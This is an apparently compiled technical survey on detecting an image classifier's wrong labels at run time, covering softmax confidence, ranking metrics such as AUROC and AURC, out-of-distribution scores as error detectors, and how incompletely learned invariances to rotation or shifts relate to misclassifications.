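# Detecting an image classifier's mistakes without out-of-distribution or adversarial detectors

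## What misclassification detection is and how it is scored

An image classifier gives every picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or fox. Today it is nearly always a neural network. Misclassification detection is the task of identifying which of its labels are wrong at run time, when the true labels are unavailable. Some papers call it failure prediction or error detection.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give two cases where misclassification detection matters: software that sorts X-rays by urgency, and a camera on an inspection line. For each image, the system has to act on the label or pass the case to a person. A test-set accuracy of 93% isn't enough to make that choice, because it describes the whole set, not any single image.

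### From a picture to a label

The network's layers transform the pixel values in sequence. The vector that enters the last layer holds the penultimate features, and its length depends on the architecture. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trains a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 512 penultimate features. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines several models, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768.

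For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The results are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest pₖ, which is also the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a toy network has two penultimate features and three classes, and a photograph produces the features (2, 1). The weights are (1, 1) for cat, (0.5, 1) for dog and (−0.5, 1) for fox, and all constants are zero. The logits are then 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for fox. The network therefore labels the photograph "cat". If the photograph actually shows a dog, the label is wrong, but every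 number in the calculation is the same.

### Accepting an answer or passing it on

A detector attaches a score s(x) to the classifier's answer on image x. Most researchers define the score so that a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right. The user sets a threshold τ, and the system accepts the answer if s(x) is at least τ and withholds it otherwise. What happens to a withheld answer depends on the application. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) mention handing over to a human or to a back-up system with other sensors, or simply triggering an alarm. Gogulapati traces the idea of withholding answers to the "reject option" of C. K. Chow, who was working on character recognition in the 1950s.

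Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts at a given threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. In Gogulapati's experiment, a ResNet-18 misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One rule, with a threshold fixed beforehand on separate labelled images, accepted 84.82% of the answers, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The rule therefore accepted roughly 174 errors and rejected about 534. It also rejected nearly 1,000 correct answers, which someone would have to review unnecessarily. A better detector rejects fewer correct answers without accepting more errors.

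### Where wrong answers come from

Image classifiers make many errors on clean test images from the same source as the training images. The image may lack the evidence needed to determine its class, or the network may have fitted its training data badly. In the narrow sense, misclassification detection means detecting these ordinary errors.

Natural corruptions such as noise, blur or JPEG compression make an image harder to classify without changing its true class. A common benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths.

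An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source than the training data, often from a class the classifier does not know. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. Any label it gives a meerkat or a house number is wrong. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is a less clear case, because the breed is new to the classifier but "ape" is still the right label.

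An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier misclassify it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that pushes the classifier furthest towards a mistake.

OOD images, adversarial examples and predictive uncertainty each have a large literature, with its own detectors and test sets. Work on predictive uncertainty aims to make a network's probabilities meaningful in general. Jaeger and colleagues found that these lines of work had developed separately from misclassification detection, even where they shared its stated purpose of stopping classifiers from failing silently. An OOD detector predicts whether an image came from outside the training distribution, whereas a misclassification detector predicts whether the classifier's label is wrong. If a classifier labels a clean test photograph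 of a dog "cat", an OOD detector should let the image pass, but a misclassification detector should flag it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that there is comparatively little work on misclassification detection.

The goal also differs from calibration, a main concern of research on uncertainty. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives 0.8 to every answer is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong. Improving calibration can even make mistakes harder to detect. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing, which tends to improve calibration, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one fell from about 91%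 to 82%.

A perturbation is a change to the image that may cause an error, such as noise, blur or an attack, while a transformation is a change the detector makes to test the prediction. The same operation can be either, so blur is a perturbation when it comes from a shaky camera and a transformation when the detector applies it. Kalita and Singh applied mild rotation, brightness and contrast changes, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression to each test image and checked whether the label stayed the same. They call these operations perturbations, but here they count as transformations because the detector applies them. If a change to the image alters neither the true class nor the prediction, the classifier has an invariance to that change.

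### Softmax confidence as the baseline

The simplest score is the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen class, which is 0.705 in the toy example. This is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and it needs no extra computation. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) credits the first use of MSP in neural networks to work from 1995 and 2000. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, published at ICLR 2017) made it the standard baseline.

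Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers and compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on test images the classifiers got right with the MSP on those they got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 97% for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also ran the same test on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and left adversarial examples to a separate paper.

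MSP was, however, a poor estimate of the probability of being right. It averaged 80% on misclassified CIFAR-10 images and 91% on images of random noise fed to the digit classifier. It can still rank predictions well, because a ranking only requires errors to score lower than correct answers, even if both score high. Corbière and colleagues point out that high values are to be expected, since MSP is by definition the largest softmax output, whether or not the label is right.

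Hendrycks and Gimpel presented MSP as a method to improve on, and asked others to test new detectors against it on their own classifiers and datasets. Papers from October and November 2026, including ones by Kalita and Singh, Shin and Kim, and Gogulapati, still use it as the baseline.

Rounding errors can make the MSP baseline look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, softmax values very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured a ranking quality of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers and 85.9% with 32-bit numbers. A new detector that beats the 32-bit baseline by a few points may not beat MSP computed with 64-bit numbers.

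Three other common scores use the same logits, and so also need just one pass through the network.

- The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest: 3 − 2 = 1 in the toy example.
- The entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how evenly they spread over the classes. Here it is about 0.71, where the maximum for three classes is 1.10. High entropy suggests an error.
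- The energy score is −log Σ exp(zₖ), or about −3.35 here. Lower energy goes with images like the training data, so detectors often use its negative.

With only two classes, MSP, margin and entropy rank images in the same order. With more classes they can disagree. The probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but the margin is about 0.02 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

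Energy also differs from the other scores in that it depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to all three logits of the toy example leaves the probabilities unchanged, so MSP, margin and entropy stay the same, but the energy drops to −8.35. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. They proposed energy for detecting OOD images, where the overall size of the logits can help. In their illustration, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an MSP of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. This example does not show whether the size of the logits also helps to find ordinary errors.

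### AUROC and the false positive rate

The best threshold depends on the application, so researchers mostly compare detectors by how well they rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Suppose a classifier has labeled five images. Three of the labels are correct, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the other two are wrong, with scores of 0.80 and 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in all of them except the one where it scores 0.60 and the wrong prediction scores 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted (the true positive rate) against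 the share of wrong predictions accepted (the false positive rate) as the threshold is lowered.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of errors the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct answers. It corresponds to one point on the curve, and lower is better. With only three correct answers, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold falls to 0.60. The system then also accepts one of the two errors, so FPR95 is 50%. OOD papers also report FPR95, but their positives are images from the training distribution and their negatives are OOD images.

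A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. On CIFAR-10 with the 110-layer network, the MSP baseline of Zhu and colleagues had an AUROC of about 91% but an FPR95 of 45%, so a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers would also have let through almost half of the errors.

### Risk-coverage curves

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, more closely matches the decision to accept or withhold an answer. Answers are accepted one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and the error rate among those accepted so far is recorded at each step. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

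| Answers accepted | Latest score | Latest answer | Error rate so far | Error rate in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | correct | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The error rates sum to about 0.983, which gives an AURC of about 0.197. No detector could bring this to zero, because the system eventually accepts every image, including the two errors. Even if both errors had the lowest scores, the AURC would be (1/4 + 2/5)/5 = 0.13. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract this best possible value and call the difference the excess AURC, or e-AURC, which is about 0.067 here. They also approximate the best value as r + (1 − r) log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's error rate. On their 10,000 test images, the approximation was within 0.00002 of the exact sum. On five images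 it gives 0.094 instead of 0.13, so it is only reliable for large test sets.

AURC depends on both how often the classifier errs and how well the detector ranks its answers. Suppose we replace each correct answer in the example with ten that have the same score, which gives 30 correct answers and two wrong ones. AUROC stays at 5/6, because 50 of the 60 pairs are ranked correctly. Each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, so the relative size of the two groups cancels out. AURC falls from 0.197 to about 0.015 because a smaller share of the answers are wrong, even though the detector ranks them no better than before.

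AURC is therefore a good choice for measuring how many errors a classifier and its detector together will let through, but a poor one for comparing detectors on classifiers of different accuracy. Subtracting the best possible AURC, which gives e-AURC, only partly removes the effect of accuracy. In the enlarged example, e-AURC also drops, from 0.067 to about 0.012. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes a further normalisation to address this remaining dependence.

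When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. Some papers therefore also report AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the class to be found. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Random guessing gets an AUPR-Error about equal to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, where 5% of the answers were wrong, the MSP baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel had an AUPR-Error of 43% and an AUROC of 93%.

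## Testing out-of-distribution scores as error detectors

Many of the scores that might catch a classifier's mistakes come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers usually test these scores by mixing images from the classifier's own test set with images from elsewhere, then measuring how well each score separates the two groups. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that tests for safety should instead measure whether a detector stops wrong answers. Researchers can measure this directly because they have the true labels of their test images.

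### Model scope and its two mismatches

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of images that it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true label of image x. A perfect error detector accepts every image in D_f and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. It is the same task as misclassification detection, though they recommend including OOD images in the tests. The scope is specific to each network, because a network with different weights will classify different images correctly. Each network therefore needs its own error detector, whereas a perfect OOD detector depends only on the training distribution.

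The two ideal detectors disagree in two situations. The OOD detector raises a false alarm when the network labels an unfamiliar image correctly, which makes the system less useful. It also misses errors on images that closely resemble the training data, and these missed errors make the system less safe.

There is also no clear line where OOD begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34. The last two columns below are calculated from those accuracies, assuming a test with equal numbers of unchanged and brightened images and a perfect OOD detector that rejects all the brightened ones.

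| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are wrong (precision) | Share of errors rejected (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.937 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The network misclassifies almost a fifth of the images brightened by a factor of 2. If these images count as OOD, the detector rejects four correct answers for every error it stops. If they don't, it should accept them all, including the errors. Individual images can also differ from the average. The network still recognises one cat at factor 4, but misclassifies a frog in an image that hasn't been brightened.

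One could call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition is clear but applies only to sets, so it can't be used to decide whether to accept a single image.

### What a perfect OOD detector would catch

For their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as the familiar images. They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets. Three contained unknown classes, three were copies of the test images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three were adversarial attacks. They tested the resulting 27 OOD sets with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 combinations.

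They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image. On unknown classes its precision was 1, since the network can't correctly classify an image whose class it doesn't have. But its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these cases it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower on altered and attacked images, and precision also fell because the network classified many of them correctly.

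The missed errors are the network's mistakes on familiar images. A follow-up by the same group, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), gives the DenseNet's test accuracy as 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of familiar and unknown images, a perfect OOD detector would therefore catch 100 of every 107 errors on CIFAR-10 (93%) and 100 of every 127 on CIFAR-100 (79%).

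These figures depend heavily on the share of images that are OOD. If only one image in a hundred showed an unknown class, the same perfect detector would catch about 13% of the CIFAR-10 network's errors. Tests with a high share of OOD images make OOD detection look much better at catching errors than it would be in a system that rarely receives such images.

### Do OOD rankings pick the best error detector?

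Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors: MSP, the energy score, each of these combined with ReAct, and two that used the penultimate features h directly. ReAct clips the largest activations before the last layer computes the logits.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from h to the nearest class average μ_c, adjusted for how the training features spread and vary together (their covariance Σ):

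s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Outside-the-Box records the smallest and largest values of each feature over the training images. These limits form a box, and the detector rejects any image whose features fall outside it. The full version uses several boxes.

For each pair of detectors, a statistical test across the 54 combinations checked whether one was reliably better. The results depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see on errors. Someone who wants to catch errors could therefore pick the wrong detector by relying on an OOD leaderboard.

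The comparison leaves out the difficulty of choosing a threshold. Outside-the-Box doesn't need one, but for the other detectors Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the kind of images the system will encounter. Dang and colleagues tested tuning without such examples, and found that thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same kind of OOD image or attack as the test data. Adding eight other kinds didn't make up for leaving that kind out. They recommend tuning on ordinary test images alone when the user doesn't know what kinds to expect.

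### Leaving misclassified images out of the fit

Detectors such as Outside-the-Box learn what normal features look like, usually from all of the classifier's training images, including those it misclassifies. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues argue that these should not serve as examples of safe inputs. In a two-dimensional map of the features, many of the 127 were far from the rest of their class.

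A box is especially sensitive to such outliers. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 for every correctly classified cat but equals 3 for one misclassified cat, the box stretches to 3 and the detector also accepts values between 1 and 3.

Removing the misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple one-box version from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but consistent gain across the 54 combinations (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, although the statistical test found a slight drop. Guérin and colleagues tried this only with Outside-the-Box. A score based on averages, such as Mahalanobis, would probably change less, because 127 images have little effect on an average over 50,000.

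### The trade-off on a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, measured both mismatches on a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. The network does object detection rather than classification, but the same kinds of detector apply. One detector used four simple image properties, including brightness and saturation, to identify OOD images. The other placed boxes around the network's activations on correct detections.

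The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The two detectors caught about the same number of errors, 4.1% of all images for the OOD detector and 4.0% for the box detector. But the OOD detector rejected correct outputs on 15.0% of all images, compared with 6.6% for the box detector.

In heavy simulated fog, the network misclassified 29.3% of images. The box detector caught just over a quarter of those errors. The OOD detector caught nearly all of them, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images, including most of those the network had classified correctly. It therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, though rejecting so many images may be acceptable if fog is rare and a pilot can take over.

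### Do these scores detect unfamiliar images at all?

Even a perfect OOD detector would be a poor error detector, and real ones are far from perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores computed from an ordinary classifier do not measure how unfamiliar an image is. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, but its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If a picture of an airplane contains some of the features it uses to recognize cats or dogs, the network may confidently call it a cat or a dog.

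Li and colleagues showed the problem by training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. (In OOD tests, AUROC compares familiar with unfamiliar images, not right with wrong answers.)

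The same thing happened with confidence. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real OOD detector has, and it still couldn't fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They treat its remaining error as the lowest any feature-based score could reach, though a nonlinear classifier might do better.

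The Mahalanobis score did worse than this, largely because it includes many feature directions that are irrelevant to a given OOD set. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required the OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different signal, the change in a network's features when parts of it are switched off. A classifier trained with OOD labels could use this signal to distinguish OOD from in-distribution inputs almost perfectly in most of the 19 settings, but no detector fitted without those labels performed nearly as well.

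Confidence-based scores are unreliable here because a network can be unsure for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Networks were less confident on these photographs than on other familiar images, and the scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, a threshold on MSP that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

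Some of this evidence doesn't count against the scores as error detectors. Low confidence on a photograph with several objects is a mistake in OOD detection, but it may be a useful warning that the classifier's label is wrong. The dogs labelled "truck" with high confidence are failures for both uses.

### Fixes that Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues also tried the main proposals for improving OOD detection. Several helped in particular cases, but none removed the underlying problem.

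- Combining feature and confidence scores helped some models on images of textures, but gave no consistent gain on other OOD sets.
- Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of extra, unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most sets of unknown classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance. It can also hurt error detection: according to the review *Open-world machine learning* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that it often makes mistakes on known classes harder to spot.
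- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar images still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only for images similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice.
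- Larger models did better, but slowly. Even with the features of ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier that had seen the OOD images still had an error of over 5% on a hard ImageNet test.

They also looked at generative models, which seem closer to addressing the right question because they estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. However, a better model of the training data can be a worse OOD detector. In their one-dimensional example, familiar points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar points one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model that best fits the familiar data is centred on 0. It gives the same score to −2, which is probably familiar, and to 2, which is probably not, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left ruins the fit, but the score then falls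 steadily from left to right and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. The best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar points lie, which can't be determined from the familiar data alone.

### Where OOD detection still helps

OOD detection is still useful for images of unknown classes. The classifier mislabels every such image, so the detector catches an error each time it rejects one. The classifier can also give these images high confidence, and MSP then misses them.

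*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested nine out-of-distribution scores on 13 architectures and found that many of the modern scores brought no practical benefit for detecting either new classes or errors.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an OOD score to MSP helps when a system meets both familiar and unknown images. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds, and every accepted unknown image counts as an error. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With clearly different images, such as handwritten digits and textures, adding the best OOD score cut the AURC (lower is better) from 0.368 to 0.313. With unknown classes that looked more like the training data, the AURC fell only from 0.202 to 0.196.

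Those figures are optimistic because the metric uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score can't make the result worse. In a stricter test, with thresholds chosen on one OOD set, CIFAR-10, and applied to another, the handwritten digits of MNIST, adding ReAct to MSP raised the F1 score only from 24.4 to 26.0 out of 100.

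## How missing invariances lead to errors

Many of a classifier's mistakes are on images of classes it was trained to recognize. Often such an image differs from the training images in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a tilted camera, dim light or a lack of color. A natural explanation is that the network never learned to ignore the difference. If so, changing an image slightly and checking whether the prediction changes might show which predictions to distrust.

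### What invariance means

Let f be the classifier and T a transformation that leaves the true class of an image x unchanged. The classifier is invariant to T if, for every x,

f(T(x)) = f(x)

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to groups of transformations. In a group, combining or undoing members always gives another member. For example, the rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. The orbit of x is the set of images that these rotations produce from x, and an invariant classifier gives the same answer for every image in the orbit.

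Whether a transformation preserves the class depends on the task. A shoe turned upside down is still a shoe, but a 6 becomes a 9. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) therefore classifies changes to an image using an oracle, such as a human judge. A change is a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same, and semantic if the label changes. A good classifier's prediction should change with semantic changes but not with nuisance ones.

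It also matters whether f stands for the features, the logits or the label. Equal features give equal logits, and equal logits give the same label, but the reverse doesn't hold. The earlier toy network classified a photograph with the features (2, 1) as a cat. All three of its classes give the second feature a weight of 1, so raising that feature from 1 to 6 adds 5 to every logit. This large change in the features leaves the probabilities unchanged.

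### Built-in and learned invariance

An invariance is built in when the architecture guarantees it for every possible input. One way to get it is to average the outputs over the group G:

f°(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

Rotating x by 90° only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same. Averaging requires four passes through the network instead of one. Another way to build in invariance is weight-tying, which forces certain weights in the network to be equal. Convolutional networks do this for shifts by applying the same filter at every position, and specialised architectures extend the idea to rotations.

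Most networks learn their invariances from data. The training images may already show objects at many angles, or the developer may add transformed copies with the same label (data augmentation). Training lowers the average loss over all the copies but doesn't force their outputs to be equal. Lyle and colleagues prove that a linear model with a strictly convex loss still becomes exactly invariant, but they have no such guarantee for the nonlinear networks used in practice. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measured the symmetry error left in a small network whose augmented training data covered every rotation. The error was about 300,000 times that of a network with built-in symmetry, which had only rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷.

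Building in an invariance isn't always the better choice, because the designer has to know the right transformations in advance and real data may follow a symmetry only roughly. In that case, strictly enforcing the symmetry can make predictions worse, according to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026). Augmentation can also lower test performance, as it did on ModelNet40 in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025). That paper found a strong bias towards certain orientations in every benchmark dataset it examined, including ModelNet40. Such a bias can hide missing invariances. If the test images mostly share the orientation of the training images, a network can score well and still fail on rotated images.

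### How a limited invariance produces an error

The hypothesis is that a network misclassifies an image when the image varies in some way, such as camera tilt, by more than the network has learned to tolerate. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by m when a photograph is upright, and this margin falls by k for each degree of tilt. The network then labels the photograph correctly up to a tilt of m/k degrees. With m = 3 and k = 0.1, the limit is 30°, so the network mislabels the same scene at 40°. For a less clear photograph with m = 1, the limit is 10°.

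Real margins don't fall in a straight line, but the example shows that a network can tolerate tilt in two ways. Its margin can fall slowly as the tilt increases (a small k), or it can start with a large margin (a large m). Only a network with k = 0 is invariant in its logits.

At run time a detector has only the tilted photograph, but it can rotate the image a few degrees each way. If a rotation brings the image back within the tolerated range, the label changes, which suggests that the original label was wrong. GIT, a detector covered in a later section, uses transformations this way to move misclassified images back into the network's "generalization area".

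### More invariant networks are more accurate

If the hypothesis holds, networks that are more stable under harmless transformations should make fewer errors. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested this on 150 ImageNet networks, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. They used the usual validation images and seven other test sets, which included sketches, artworks, blurred images and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

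Their measure, effective invariance (EI), compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a transformed copy. If p is the classifier's confidence on the original and pₜ its confidence on the copy, then

EI = √(p · pₜ) if both labels agree, and 0 otherwise

If a network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.9 on the original image and 0.4 on the transformed copy, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it predicts "dog" on the copy, its score is 0, whatever its confidence. Deng and colleagues averaged this score over all images in a test set. They measured it for rotation, averaging the results for turns of 90°, 180° and 270°, and for conversion to grayscale.

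On every test set, networks with higher EI tended to be more accurate. Deng and colleagues stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, then computed the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line. It was above 0.84 for rotation. For grayscale, it was 0.90 on the validation images and 0.94 on the artworks, where colours often differ from those in photographs. The pattern also held for 90 CIFAR-10 networks.

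A similar relation appeared for a single network across different test sets. Each of six networks was more accurate on the ImageNet-C test sets where its EI was higher, with r above 0.90 in every case. These sets contain images with corruptions such as noise and blur.

Part of this correlation comes from confidence. EI can never exceed the square root of the original confidence, so a network with low confidence gets a low score even if its label never changes. Deng and colleagues tested average confidence and label agreement separately. On the ordinary validation images, each tracked accuracy clearly. On the harder test sets, confidence did poorly, and agreement did somewhat worse than EI. Stability therefore seems to add something to average confidence on shifted images, but its contribution on ordinary images is much less clear.

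How closely invariance tracks accuracy also depends on how invariance is measured. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two full sets of softmax probabilities, not just the top labels. Lower values mean more invariance, so the divergence should correlate negatively with accuracy. The correlation (r) was −0.86 on the validation images but ranged from −0.30 to 0.13 on three harder sets. On hard images the probabilities are often spread almost evenly over the classes, so they can be similar even when the top label changes.

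These results don't establish that invariance causes accuracy, because larger training sets raised both and could have done so for separate reasons. Comparing networks of the same architecture is a little more informative. Fourteen ResNet-50s trained with strong augmentation followed the general trend on the validation images and the artworks, but not on the photographs chosen to be hard. Three ResNet-50s trained on more real images followed the trend on all three sets. This suggests that artificial variation doesn't fully substitute for the variation in real photographs, though three networks are a small sample.

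### Learned invariance may not carry over to new images

To study what networks learn from data augmentation, Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), rotating the training images by multiples of 90°. During training, they measured how much each network's outputs varied across the four rotations of an image, using images from both datasets.

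Each network's outputs varied little when images from its own training dataset were rotated. But as the digit network became more stable on rotated digits, it became less stable on rotated clothes. The rotations were the same, so the network had not learned a general rule for ignoring them. A network that averages its outputs over the four rotations would have a variance of exactly zero on both datasets.

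The transfer was worse in one direction than in the other. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, suggests that the greater variety of the clothing pictures may explain this, because learned invariances may extend between training examples but not far beyond them. That would fit the hypothesis about errors, although the experiment measured only the variance of the outputs. A network trained on digits can't label a shirt correctly at any angle, so its accuracy on clothes would be uninformative.

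Another experiment by Lyle supports the view that augmentation leads to something closer to memorising. It compared the gradients of the loss, which show how the weights would change to fit each image better. If a network is truly invariant to rotation, all four rotations of an image give the same gradient, so a batch of eight images, each in four rotations, gives at most eight different gradients. Networks that averaged over rotations showed this pattern on CIFAR-10. In a network trained only with augmentation, the gradients for rotations of one image were about as independent as those for unrelated images.

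### The right label for different reasons

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of a small five-layer network on transformed digits. The digits exclude 9 because a rotated 6 looks like it. All three versions were trained on augmented images. One also had invariance built in through weight-tying, and another had a penalty for changes in the logits.

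Two of the measures compare more than the predicted labels. The logit error is half the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its transformed copy, so 0 means the logits are identical. Saliency similarity compares maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction, after turning the maps back to the same orientation. A value of 1 means that the same parts of the digit mattered in both images.

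| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Built-in invariance | 96.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

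The network trained with augmentation alone was nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, and its softmax probabilities changed only moderately under rotation. But its logits changed a lot, and it relied on different parts of a digit at different angles. In a map of the penultimate features, rotated copies of one digit could lie far apart but still within their class's region. In effect, the network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

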